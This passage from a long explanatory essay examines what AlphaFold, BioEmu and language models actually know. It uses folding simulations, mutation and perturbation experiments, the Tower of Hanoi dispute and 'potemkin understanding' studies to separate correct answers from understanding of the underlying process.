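D. E. Shaw Research, a New York laboratory, built a supercomputer called Anton specifically for molecular dynamics. In *Atomic-Level Characterization of the Structural Dynamics of Proteins*, Shaw, Maragakis and colleagues (2010) used Anton to study how proteins fold and change shape. John Jumper, who later worked on AlphaFold, was a co-author.

A year later, in *How Fast-Folding Proteins Fold*, Lindorff-Larsen, Piana and colleagues (2011) used one force field to simulate 12 fast-folding proteins of 10 to 80 amino acids, some made of helices, some of sheets and some of both. Eleven folded unaided into their measured structures. The twelfth was unstable in its measured shape, so they replaced it with a related protein of the same overall structure, which did fold.

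They then simulated each protein near its melting temperature, where it folds and unfolds repeatedly. The runs lasted from 100 microseconds to 1 millisecond and together covered about 8 milliseconds and more than 400 folding or unfolding events. For eight of the 12 proteins, the typical folded shape was within 2 ångströms of the measured one. The three with the largest errors were all bundles of three helices, which suggests a small remaining fault in the force field.

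In these simulations, the chain usually took roughly the right overall shape early, held there by a few contacts between distant parts, and most of the other contacts formed later. The pieces of structure that kept appearing briefly in the unfolded chain tended to settle first, much as Levinthal suggested in 1969. In nine of the 11 proteins whose folding routes the researchers compared, the routes were variations on a single one.

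One of the two exceptions gives the best evidence that the simulated routes are realistic. Natural protein G has two hairpin-shaped pieces, and laboratory experiments had shown that one of them folds first. In a redesigned version, the other folds first. The protein simulated on Anton had a sequence between the natural and redesigned ones, and it sometimes took one route and sometimes the other.

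Other comparisons with experiment went less well. Rose cites the biophysicist Tobin Sosnick and colleagues, who found that the unfolded chains in these simulations form too many hydrogen bonds with themselves. The simulations reached the right final shapes despite this error, so a correct final shape is limited evidence for a correct path, even when the method is built on physics. The 12 proteins were also chosen because they fold quickly, and most proteins are larger and slower to fold.

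### Whether structure predictors retrace the path

Programs that predict protein structures also pass through a series of shapes as they work towards an answer. Unger and Moult had expected in 1993 that a successful program would have to copy the folding pathway, which gave a reason to check whether these shapes resemble the ones a real protein passes through. Outeiral, Nissley and Deane (2022) made this comparison for eight programs in *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding*.

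Outeiral and his co-authors collected 170 proteins whose folding other researchers had measured in the laboratory. Ninety fold in a single step, and 80 pass through at least one intermediate stage. They modified seven of the programs to print their intermediate shapes, then produced 200 trajectories per protein with five of the programs and 10 per protein with the two slowest. They counted a trajectory as single-step folding if all parts of the protein came together at once, and as folding in stages otherwise.

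They scored each method by its AUROC, the chance that it correctly ranks a randomly chosen pair of proteins, one that folds in a single step and one that folds in stages. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. With 10 trajectories per protein, the seven programs scored between 0.560 and 0.675, and the best was RoseTTAFold, a neural network from David Baker's laboratory. A baseline that used only the number of amino acids in the chain scored 0.739. All seven programs did better than guessing, so their intermediate shapes contain some information about folding, but all did worse than the baseline.

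AlphaFold 2 could not be tested on equal terms. Showing its intermediate shapes requires extra networks that DeepMind had not released, so DeepMind's team supplied the trajectories, one for each protein, which is too few to calculate a comparable AUROC. After allowing for the slightly unequal groups, AlphaFold 2 classified 61 per cent of the proteins correctly, about the same as RoseTTAFold.

Two further tests went no better:

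- **Speed.** For 79 proteins that fold in a single step, the researchers compared the point in the trajectory where folding began with the measured folding rate. Most programs showed only a weak relationship, and in some it ran the wrong way. Chain length again did better than all seven.
- **Intermediate shapes.** For 11 proteins, experiments had shown which parts fold first. Of the five programs with enough trajectories, only one did better than chance at picking those parts, and RoseTTAFold did worse than chance. AlphaFold 2 had little overlap with the measurements on seven of the nine proteins for which the researchers report its results.

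Many of the intermediate shapes were physically impossible. Even with the best programs, including AlphaFold 2, about 30 to 40 per cent of the shapes had overlapping atoms.

The test has limits, which Outeiral and his co-authors acknowledge. Laboratories sometimes disagree about whether a protein folds in one step or several, and the answer can depend on temperature and acidity. The programs' designers also never meant the intermediate shapes to represent moments in time. The results therefore don't count against the final structures. They are good evidence that a program can predict a protein's final structure without having learned how it folds. EVfold, which produced the least accurate structures, was second best at telling the two kinds of folding apart when it had 200 trajectories per protein.

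*Unavailability of experimental 3D structural data on protein folding dynamics* (Wells, Newaz and colleagues, 2025) later tested AlphaFold 2 on proteins that start to fold while the cell is still making them, as about a third of the proteins in the bacterium *E. coli* do. AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of these unfinished chains poorly. The evidence is thin, because the researchers searched the literature and found only six studies that give three-dimensional structures of folding intermediates, each covering one protein. Half-folded chains rarely keep one shape long enough to measure. No collection comparable to AlphaFold's training data exists for the folding process, and a blind contest in predicting folding pathways would have few measured pathways to score entries against.

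### Emulators

Researchers have since trained neural networks on the output of molecular dynamics simulations. *AI-based Methods for Simulating, Sampling, and Predicting Protein Ensembles* (2025) calls these networks ensemble emulators. In an ordinary simulation, the protein can stay in one shape for millions of nearly identical frames. An emulator generates separate examples of the shapes the protein takes, ideally in the right proportions, without simulating the motion between them.

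BioEmu, from Microsoft Research, is the best known of these models. According to *Scalable emulation of protein equilibrium ensembles with generative deep learning* (Lewis, Hempel and colleagues, 2025), it passes AlphaFold 2's internal description of a protein sequence to a second network that generates structures. The researchers trained it on predicted structures, more than 200 milliseconds of molecular dynamics simulation, and about 500,000 laboratory measurements of protein stability.

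In a preliminary test, the BioEmu team trained a version of the program on 11 of the 12 Anton proteins and compared its output for the remaining one with the Anton simulation, repeating this for each protein in turn. The average error was 0.74 kilocalories per mole, about as large as the difference between the results of two ordinary force fields. An error of that size makes the predicted relative frequency of two shapes wrong by a factor of about three. The team estimated that the Anton simulations would take between 2,000 and more than 100,000 hours on one graphics processor, while BioEmu took between a minute and an hour.

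BioEmu reproduces how often a protein takes each shape. Lewis and colleagues state that it doesn't model dynamics, so it doesn't show the order of the shapes or how long the changes take.

Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Performance of BioEmu in Understanding Protein Dynamics*, tested the program independently. It agreed well with molecular dynamics about which parts of a protein are flexible in 39 of 50 proteins. It did much worse at predicting the effects of mutations, and in three proteins linked to cancer it could not separate the mutations that drive the disease from harmless ones. They also tested ten proteins that change shape when they bind a partner. Without the partner, the unbound shape should be more common, but BioEmu favoured the bound shape in all ten. The likely reason is that the structure databases behind its training contain many proteins in their bound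 form.

In November 2026, *BioEmu2* (Gastegger, Foster and colleagues, 2026) added time to the model. The new version takes a starting shape and a length of time, and generates a shape the molecule might have after that time. Repeating this gives a sequence of shapes separated by very long gaps in time. In one example, part of a protein called PUMA folds into a helix as it attaches to another protein, MCL-1. The researchers generated 500 of these sequences, covering more than three seconds in total. At 2.5 femtoseconds a step, ordinary molecular dynamics would have needed over 10^15 steps to cover the same time. PUMA attached correctly in 78 per cent of the sequences, and in about three-quarters of those it first formed a helix in the wrong position.

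A laboratory could check this specific prediction about a folding path. Until one does, there is little reason to rely on it, because nearly all the simulations used to train BioEmu2 on motion lasted a microsecond or less. Gastegger and colleagues call its predictions for slower processes, including folding, "qualitative hypotheses". On a timescale of 100 nanoseconds, which the training data do cover, it matched molecular dynamics for most of the 78 systems they tested, though the shapes it predicted sometimes changed too quickly.

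| Method | Final shape | How often each shape occurs | Path and speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular dynamics on Anton | Yes, for 12 small proteins | Yes, as far as the force field is right | Yes, with some errors in the unfolded chain |
| AlphaFold 2 | Yes, for most single proteins | No | No |
| BioEmu | Yes | Approximately, with a bias towards bound shapes | No |
| BioEmu2 | Yes | Approximately | Close to simulation over 100 nanoseconds, unproven for folding |

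An emulator trained on molecular dynamics is a simulation of a simulation. It can reproduce the force field's errors and add its own, so agreement with Anton's simulations shows only that it reproduces those simulations well. Testing whether it matches real proteins requires laboratory measurements, such as the protein stabilities that Lewis and colleagues used. On proteins held out of training, BioEmu's predicted stabilities differed from the measured values by about 0.9 kilocalories per mole on average.

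### Folds and folding

By the time Outeiral's results appeared, structural biologists were already arguing about what AlphaFold had solved. Helliwell's *The protein folding problem is solved. But the debate continues* (2022) describes two articles published within weeks of each other, "Structural biology is solved – now what?" and "The protein-folding problem: Not yet solved", the second by Peter Moore and three colleagues in *Science*. Moore's group held that solving the problem means predicting structures "starting from first principles based on the underlying physics and chemistry". They added that even AlphaFold's best predictions were only about as accurate as a rather blurred laboratory structure, with a resolution no better than about 4 ångströms.

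Helliwell, a crystallographer, tried AlphaFold on an enzyme he worked on as a doctoral student in the 1970s. He adjusted the predicted structure to fit X-ray data with a resolution of 2 ångströms, and found that it fitted about as well as structures at that resolution usually do. He reckoned that the prediction would have saved him about a year. Because he adjusted the atoms to match the data, the fit shows that the prediction was a good starting point, but not that it was as accurate as the adjusted structure.

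At the end of 2022, Chen, Hassan and colleagues took Moore's side in *Protein folds vs. protein folding*. They compare AlphaFold to fast-forwarding a film to its last scene: "we know how it ends, but we don't know why." In their view, science usually moves from observation to patterns and then to theory. Tycho Brahe recorded where the planets went, Kepler found laws that described their orbits, and Newton explained those laws. They think AlphaFold has reached Kepler's stage, and that folding still needs a theory to explain the patterns.

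They also suggest what such a theory might explain. Helices and sheets are the only regular arrangements in which a long chain can satisfy all its hydrogen bonds, so proteins have to be built mostly from them. A typical unit of about 130 amino acids has around ten such pieces. If each can be a helix or a strand of a sheet, there are 2^10, or 1,024, combinations, not counting the ways of joining them. Chen and colleagues estimate that a unit has at most about 10,000 possible frameworks. If that is right, it would help explain why the same folds recur so often in nature, which a list of predicted coordinates does not explain.

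The comparison with Kepler is a good argument for continuing the research, but it also counts against dismissing AlphaFold. Kepler's laws gave the positions of the planets correctly before Newton explained them. Moore's definition is open to a similar objection. It requires the result AlphaFold produces, a structure, but also restricts how a program can reach it, so a program that was right about every protein would not qualify if it had learned from examples.

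CASP's organisers had set a narrower problem, structure prediction, and their 2020 verdict was about that. People had called it the protein folding problem long before AlphaFold, with some justification. *Principles and Overview of Sampling Methods for Modeling Macromolecular Structure and Dynamics* counts finding an algorithm for predicting structures as one part of the folding problem. The organisers could therefore say that AlphaFold had solved part of the problem, but Moore and Chen were right to object when people dropped the words "part of".

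*Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) goes much further in AlphaFold's favour. It argues that AlphaFold 2 is a "better-reduced" description of protein folding than our best physical theories, because it reaches the structure with far fewer calculations. That is plausible for the relation between a sequence and its final shape but hard to accept for the folding process, since Outeiral's team found that AlphaFold 2's intermediate stages were a poor guide to how fast proteins fold or what they look like on the way. The article also says that physics-based simulation is still not feasible for structures of more than 50 amino acids, although Anton had simulated the folding of a protein with 80 in 2011.

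Much of the disagreement goes away if the three questions about proteins are taken separately. The first is what shape a single chain ends up in, and blind tests show that this is largely answered. The second is which forces do the folding, and this is partly answered, because the force fields can fold a dozen small proteins but still make noticeable errors. The third is how a chain gets to its final shape, and how fast, which is known in detail for only a few proteins. *Protein Dynamics Beyond Structure Prediction* (Griffié, Shashkova and colleagues, 2026) lists what biologists still cannot predict in general, including how mutations push a protein towards misfolding and how folding competes with clumping. These gaps matter in medicine because misfolded proteins are involved in Alzheimer's and Parkinson's diseases.

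Researchers can check a predicted protein structure against a measured one, but a folding simulation is evidence about a process, so they also have to check it against measured folding times and intermediates. A good enough simulation would in principle produce the final structure too. However, simulating even the smallest proteins takes thousands of processor hours, so nobody could simulate the more than 200 million whose structures AlphaFold has predicted. Conversely, many folding simulations start from a known final structure and use it to speed up the search for the folding path.

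### Whether an unexplained prediction is knowledge

Most of those 200 million structures have never been checked in a laboratory, and nobody can fully explain how AlphaFold arrived at them. The philosopher Daria Zakharova, in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, argues that this forces a choice, because three plausible claims cannot all be true:

1. AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge.
2. A prediction that nobody has confirmed is scientific knowledge only if it follows from theories, laws or mechanisms that are themselves scientific knowledge.
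3. Scientific knowledge cannot be "strongly opaque", meaning that no human knows it or has any way of getting at it.

She supports the first claim by pointing out that scientists build on structures from the database, often without testing them first. If something plays the same role in science as knowledge, she sees little point in calling it anything else. For the second, she imagines a guru with a good record of predicting discoveries that will win Nobel Prizes. Nobody would say the guru had made the discoveries. By contrast, physicists could claim to know that black holes exist decades before anyone photographed one, because the prediction came from general relativity. The third claim seems obvious if one imagines a sealed box falling from the sky, full of information that nobody can read.

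Zakharova keeps the first two and gives up the third. She relies on the philosopher Alexander Bird, who holds that scientific knowledge belongs to science collectively and need not be in any individual's head. She argues that if AlphaFold has implicitly learned a general principle of folding, that principle can be part of scientific knowledge even though no human can state it.

Much depends on that "if". Outeiral's results are evidence against one version of it, in which the principle describes how the chain moves. AlphaFold may still have learned general regularities that link sequences to final shapes, and those might be enough for her second claim. But biologists already knew some of these regularities, such as the tendency of touching positions to change together across species, so those are not opaque.

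It may be easier to give up the second claim. Zakharova defends it by arguing that someone who knows that almost every lottery ticket loses still doesn't know that their own ticket will lose. But every lottery ticket has the same odds, whereas AlphaFold's answer depends on the particular protein and comes with a confidence score for each part of the predicted structure. If the sequence were different enough to fold differently, the program would usually give a different answer. The guru example is mostly about who deserves a prize, which is a separate question from whether a prediction can give us knowledge.

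The first claim also needs narrowing, because the database contains poor predictions as well as good ones. Helliwell reports that the crystallographer Tom Terwilliger calls all of them "hypotheses", which is a sensible way to treat them when designing an experiment. Still, a biologist who looks up an ordinary single-chain protein can reasonably claim to know the approximate shape of its high-confidence parts, though not of a low-confidence loop.

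## Experiments that change the question to see whether the ability is real

A biologist who treats a confident AlphaFold prediction as knowledge assumes that the program would predict a different structure if the sequence were different enough to fold differently. Researchers can test this by altering the sequence and running the program again. This perturbation experiment follows the logic of Harding and Sharadin's check on addition. A system can fail by giving the same answer after a change that matters or a different answer after one that doesn't.

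The experimenter also has to know the right answer to the altered question, which is easy for a sum but hard for a protein that nobody has made.

### Damaged proteins

Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026), in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, took 200 proteins and replaced 5, 10, 20, 40 or 70 per cent of the amino acids in each. They chose replacements that would do as much damage as possible, such as replacing a small amino acid that avoids water with a large one that mixes with it. Most of the changes were near the middle of the chain, which is more likely to lie in the protein's core. They then compared AlphaFold 3's prediction for each damaged sequence with its prediction for the original, and counted the two as the same fold if their TM-score was at least 0.5.

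With 40 per cent of the amino acids replaced, single-chain proteins on average kept the same predicted fold, as did just over 40 per cent of multi-chain proteins. The predictions collapsed only at 70 per cent replacement. Deleting a tenth of the amino acids also left most single-chain predictions intact. The results were the same whether or not the protein resembled anything in the training data. The surfaces where chains touch were more sensitive, and about half of them no longer matched the original prediction when 20 per cent of the amino acids were replaced.

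The program is right to keep its prediction through some mutations, since natural relatives that share only about a third of their amino acids usually have the same fold. But natural selection removed the changes that would have ruined those proteins, whereas Feldman and colleagues picked changes likely to ruin theirs. A folded protein is only slightly more stable than an unfolded one, and dozens of bad substitutions would very probably eliminate the difference. Most of the heavily damaged chains therefore probably have no stable shape. Nobody made them in a laboratory, though, and the experiment compared the program's predictions with its own earlier one. It measured how much the prediction changed, so the conclusion that the prediction was wrong is an inference, though a strong one.

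The inference is strongest for 15 proteins that can switch between two folds. Feldman and colleagues mutated the regions that earlier laboratory work had shown to trigger the switch. At mutation levels up to about 40 per cent, the predictions still had an average TM-score of 0.63 against the originals.

AlphaFold 3's confidence also fell, but slowly. The score that ranks its predictions averaged 0.73 with 5 per cent of the amino acids replaced and 0.62 with 20 per cent replaced. Biologists commonly take 0.6 as the threshold for high confidence, so a user would get a warning about a protein with 40 per cent of its amino acids replaced, but often not about one with 20 per cent replaced.

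Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, altered only the pocket where a small molecule binds. They began with CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Positively charged amino acids in the pocket attract ATP's negative charges. AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs all placed ATP in roughly the right position in the natural enzyme. The researchers then replaced every amino acid lining the pocket with glycine, the smallest one, which removes those attractions, but all four programs still placed ATP in the same position. When they filled the pocket with 11 phenylalanines, bulky amino acids that avoid water, two of the programs still put ATP entirely inside it, and several predictions had overlapping atoms.

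The programs might have memorised CDK2 with ATP, which was in their training data, but the result was much the same for a drug bound to the enzyme MEK1, a complex absent from that data. Masters and colleagues then tested AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes with damaged binding pockets. Among the complexes with a confidence score above 80, it had placed the molecule correctly in 78 per cent before the damage. Afterwards, the molecule stayed in its original position in 42 to 52 per cent, depending on the kind of change. The damage therefore altered many of the predictions, but most of the correct placements remained even though the changes should have removed the reason for them.

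These programs have to place the molecule somewhere, and they can signal that it doesn't bind only by reporting low confidence. They also learned from complexes that really form, a limitation that Lu and Huang pointed out for designed binders. These limits help explain the error, but it is still serious for a chemist who wants to know whether a mutation will stop a drug from working. The programs responded better when the researchers altered the small molecule instead. Each methyl group added to a sugar reduces its ability to form hydrogen bonds with its pocket. Chai-1, one of the four programs, moved the sugar away at the first addition, and AlphaFold 3 moved it out step by step.

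Pratt, Elliott and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaFold 2, but not AlphaFold 3, predicts confident but unrealistic β-solenoid structures*, shuffled the repeating part of the human protein mucin 22. AlphaFold 2 predicted that the scrambled sequence would form a β-solenoid, a coil of flat strands, with an average confidence of 90 out of 100, compared with 78 for the coil of the natural protein. The scrambled coil had a column of negatively charged amino acids stacked inside it, whose charges would repel one another.

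The researchers then generated 78 random sequences, each a short unit repeated ten times. AlphaFold 2 predicted β-solenoids for 32 of them. For another sequence, its two best predictions were a β-solenoid and a single long helix, with confidence scores of 92 and 87. AlphaFold 3 predicted even more β-solenoids, 44, but usually with low confidence. Its average confidence was 61, against 77 for AlphaFold 2.

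In a related study in *PNAS*, George Makhatadze, a biologist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, found that AlphaFold 2 and a rival program, RoseTTAFold2, gave physically implausible structures for altered sequences (RPI, 2026). Programs that learn mainly from sequences, such as ESMFold, made fewer such errors. All of them did badly with amino acids that can gain or lose a proton, and every program's estimates of its own accuracy were higher than the results justified. Makhatadze recommends checking predictions with molecular dynamics. This takes much less computing than simulating folding from scratch, because the simulation starts from the predicted shape and only has to show whether it holds together. Pratt and colleagues ran microsecond-long simulations of some of their coils and found that some were unstable.

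### Why the old shape survives

AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from a list of related sequences as well as the protein's own. A chain that keeps 60 per cent of its amino acids still resembles the natural protein's relatives, so the database search probably returns much the same list, which still points to the original shape. ESMFold, which Meta developed, uses no such list, and its predictions changed much sooner as amino acids were replaced. With 40 per cent of one protein replaced, ESMFold's new prediction had a TM-score of 0.29 against its original, while AlphaFold 3's had 0.75. Feldman and colleagues note that nobody knows whether ESMFold's new shapes are correct, so the changes don't show that it passed the test.

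Gut, Kleinschmidt and Lemmin (2026), in *Synthetic sequence alignments as programmable probes of learned conformational landscapes*, changed the list of related sequences instead of the protein. They used 87 pairs of measured structures in which similar sequences take different folds. For each structure, a design program wrote 128 artificial sequences that should fold into that shape, and the researchers gave these to AlphaFold 2, AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold2 in place of the natural relatives. This recovered 150 of the 174 structures, many more than the natural lists did. The experiment shows that the programs respond strongly to the list, but not that they could find those shapes unaided, because the researchers built the lists from the target structures. The programs also respond to the protein's own sequence, which affected the outcome when the list and the protein pointed to different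 folds.

James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov published the main evidence in AlphaFold's favor in *Physical Review Letters* in 2022. They gave AlphaFold 2 a protein's sequence without any related sequences, together with candidate shapes, some nearly right and some badly wrong. The program's confidence ranked the candidates by accuracy just as well as the best existing methods did. Roney and Ovchinnikov concluded that AlphaFold had learned an approximate energy function, a way of scoring how well a sequence suits a shape. On this view, the program uses related sequences to work out roughly where to search among possible shapes, and the energy function helps it settle on a good one there. *Protein Language Models and Structure Prediction* (2022) gives the same account of their result.

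This is compatible with what Feldman and colleagues found. A scoring rule can pick the best of several shapes for a sequence but be a poor guide to whether that shape is stable, because stability depends on a comparison with the unfolded chain. If AlphaFold starts from a list that points to the natural fold, and no other compact shape suits the damaged sequence better, it will predict the natural fold. AlphaFold 2 appears to have learned something real about which shapes suit which sequences, but it is much weaker at predicting whether a mutated protein still folds at all.

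This also limits the claim that AlphaFold has knowledge. A natural protein's relatives are good evidence about its shape, so the prediction does depend on the facts. But if someone has mutated the protein heavily, its relatives are evidence about a different protein. Biologists who use AlphaFold to study the effects of mutations or design new sequences are therefore relying on it where these experiments found it least responsive.

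### Word problems with an extra sentence

Language models first became known for the opposite failure, in which an irrelevant change alters the answer. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published GSM-Symbolic, which turned 100 school arithmetic problems into templates whose names and numbers could be changed. They also added clauses that sound relevant but are not. For example, if a shop sells 23 lamps on Monday and 34 on Tuesday, the total is 57 even if 5 of Tuesday's lamps are green. Models of that time often used the extra number anyway, for instance by subtracting it, and a single added clause cut accuracy by up to 65 per cent.

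That result no longer holds for problems at this level. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) changed the same 100 problems in several ways and to different degrees, including by adding irrelevant material, lengthening the context, rewording and reformatting. Only GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, collapsed when the researchers added distractions or a lot of extra text. Rewording and reformatting had little effect on the stronger models.

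Some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the questions. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on GSM-Symbolic and notes that the problems were public before the model's training ended, so it may have seen them. A perturbation test works because the altered questions are new, and they become less so once they are published. The same study found that the model was no more robust when it could write and run code, and correct it over several rounds, than when it reasoned in words.

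In July 2026 the *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) applied similar changes to harder problems, taken from an olympiad-style mathematics competition for AI. It renamed variables, added typing errors and plausible distractions, moved problems to a different setting, and had experts make edits that exploit mathematical conventions without changing the answer. Some of these changes still lowered the accuracy of leading models. Models may be easiest to distract near the limit of their ability, as students probably are. If so, failing a reworded olympiad problem shows that a model doesn't understand that problem well, but is much poorer evidence that it can't reason in general.

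### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Another way to change a question is to make it bigger while keeping the rules the same. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple did this with four kinds of puzzle in a much-disputed experiment, *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They gave the puzzles to reasoning models, which are language models that write out long working before they answer.

The Tower of Hanoi is the best known of the four. A player has to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a stopping place and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, although a simple rule gives every move.

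Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost always right with 5 disks and began to fail at 8. Every model's accuracy eventually fell to near zero on every puzzle. Close to that point, the models wrote less working, though most were well within their output limits. Putting the solution method in the prompt made no real difference on the two puzzles where the researchers tried it. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

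*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply drafted mostly by the language model Claude Opus, raised two serious objections. The first was that no model could have listed the moves for fifteen disks, however well it reasoned. The solution takes 32,767 moves, and Lawsen estimated that each move takes about 10 tokens, the units in which a model produces text, usually words or parts of words. The full list would therefore need about 328,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. The second objection was that some versions of River Crossing have no solution. In this puzzle, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle can't be solved, but the models had been given a score of zero for failing to solve it.

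Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Nearly all of the programs were correct, but he ran only a few trials. In his first draft, he wrongly assumed that models write out the whole list of moves again at every step of their working.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They replied that the models collapsed well before reaching any output limit. With 8 disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255. Models also failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. They are right that the output limit can't explain those failures.

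A long list of moves is a hard test even for a solver that has the right method. If the solver gets each move right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets all *L* moves right with probability *p*^*L*.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens to list them | Chance of a perfect list at 99% per move | At 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
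| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | under 0.01% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | practically zero | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically zero | practically zero |

A solver that follows the right method and slips once in a hundred moves would appear to collapse between 5 and 8 disks. But a constant slip rate can't fully explain Claude's results. Its first error came at about move 40, which suggests a slip rate of around one in 40. At that rate it would have solved fewer than half of the 5-disk puzzles, yet it solved nearly all of them. Its error rate must have risen as the stack grew, even though each move follows the same rule. So Shojaee and colleagues found a real weakness, but the collapse to zero exaggerated it.

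They rejected tests that allow programs. They argued that a student who gets an integral from software hasn't shown an understanding of integration, and they cited Searle's Chinese room to make the same point about tools. They also noted that programs for these puzzles are probably in the models' training data. This is a good objection to Lawsen's test, because writing the standard program for Hanoi may require only memory. Their own test has the opposite problem, because listing thousands of moves without an error takes stamina that most people also lack.

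Later work separated the two abilities. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) gave the model the best strategy in the prompt, so that it only had to carry it out, and asked for one move at a time without showing it the earlier moves. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini then made errors in at most 8 per cent of attempts at any step. When errors are rare and scattered, asking several times and taking a vote can correct them. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) had already used single steps and voting to complete the 20-disk puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. As in van Duijn and colleagues' Hanabi example, the larger system has an ability that the model alone lacks.

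Voting worked less well on Checkers Jumping, in which red and blue pieces in a row must swap sides by sliding and jumping. Most moves were easy, but on larger boards o4-mini got a few particular moves wrong more than half the time, so voting tended to choose the wrong move. Different models got different moves wrong. Pushkin and Abbé improved the results by having the model predict several moves ahead and combining the overlapping predictions. With this method o4-mini solved boards with 13 pieces on each side, whereas predicting one move at a time had failed beyond 11. The newer GPT-5.2, using the same method, solved boards with 17 on each side, which take 323 moves, in 80 per cent of attempts.

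In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, on nine puzzles and again found that accuracy often dropped by more than half past some level of difficulty. They had predicted that a model that genuinely reasons would get worse gradually, so they took sudden drops as a sign of pattern matching. But their formula for the Tower of Hanoi, *p*^*L*, produces a sudden drop whatever the source of the errors, so a steep curve is weak evidence for either side.

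### Correct orbits and correct definitions

A third method keeps the subject the same and asks a different kind of question about it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a neural network to predict planetary orbits, which it did very accurately. They then trained it a little further on a small set of examples in which the right output was the force acting on the planet. If the network represented orbits in Newton's way, it should have needed only a few examples to get the forces right. Instead its forces were wrong, and when the researchers searched for a formula that fitted them, they got a nonsensical law of gravity.

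Chen and colleagues compared AlphaFold to Kepler, who described the planets' paths before Newton explained them, and this network seems to be a literal case. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up, reports that the failure persisted with training sets of up to 20 billion tokens and investigates why. One plausible reason is that the task never required forces, because anyone who knows the shape of an orbit and the speed along it can predict a planet's position without them. The network was still right about the orbits, but its success did not extend to a closely related question, much as AlphaFold 2's success with final structures did not extend to folding pathways.

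Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on concepts in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They argue that a few good exam questions can show that a person understands a concept because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and one question will reveal it. If a language model can misunderstand in ways that no person does, it may pass the exam without understanding the concept. They call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

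"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether seven models could use concepts they could define. The models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94 per cent of the definitions were correct. When asked to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed on 40 per cent of requests to produce an example and 40 per cent of requests to edit one. On yes-or-no questions about whether something was an example, they were wrong about 28 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. (The paper reports this as 0.55, on a scale where 1 means guessing.) In one case GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that did not fit it, and then correctly said that they didn't rhyme.

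The models' gap between defining a concept and using it was real, but it is less certain that people don't have it too. Many teachers have met students who can recite a definition but can't apply it, so a correct definition may be poor evidence of understanding in people as well. The GPT-4o example is more persuasive, because a person who can explain the scheme and recognise the error would normally fix it. All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, and their failure rates varied a lot. When asked for a correct example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed 23 per cent of the time and Qwen2-VL 62 per cent. These figures will become outdated, but anyone can repeat the test on a newer model.

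### Same answer, different process

A system that passes every test of this kind has the ability, in Harding and Sharadin's sense, but the tests don't show how it produces its answers. In Sudoku, for example, a person can complete a hard grid, and so can the small specialised network that *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) describes, which repeatedly crosses out candidate digits. The network left about 1 in 8,000 test puzzles unsolved and answered a few wrongly. Nobody could tell from a correctly finished grid whether the person or the network had completed it.

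In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) use the term "ascription fallacy" for inferring that a machine works the way a person does because its performance matches a person's. Their target is Centaur, a language model that its developers trained further on more than ten million decisions by people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices well, and its developers proposed it as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. Da Pelo and colleagues object that Centaur was trained to match people's choices, so the match is unsurprising and gives little evidence about the process behind it.

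One test used a standard experiment in which people learn by trial and error which pairs of choices lead to rewards. Five other language models, which received a description of the task but no training on the psychology data, predicted 300 human decisions about as well as Centaur did, and in some cases the difference was not statistically significant. Centaur's training on that data was therefore not needed for the result. But the comparison covers only one task, and it can't show by itself that any of these models works differently from a person.

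The LAPITHS framework scores a system on how many of the mechanisms in a chosen theory of the mind it contains, how wide a range of tasks it can handle, and how closely its accuracy, mistakes and response times match those of people. The mechanisms count for half of the total, and the formula for that half gives almost exactly the weighted share of the theory's mechanisms that the system has. Much therefore depends on which theory the judge picks. Mistakes and response times are more useful to someone who distrusts theories, because two systems that give the same right answers may still make different mistakes and slow down on different problems.

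Da Pelo and colleagues ask whether a machine explains human thought, not whether it can do a task. They mention that an aeroplane flies by different means from a bird. This makes it a poor model of a bird, but it really flies, and a system that solves Sudokus by an inhuman method really solves them. The method matters to a user when it leads to different failures, such as AlphaFold 3's confident answers about damaged proteins.

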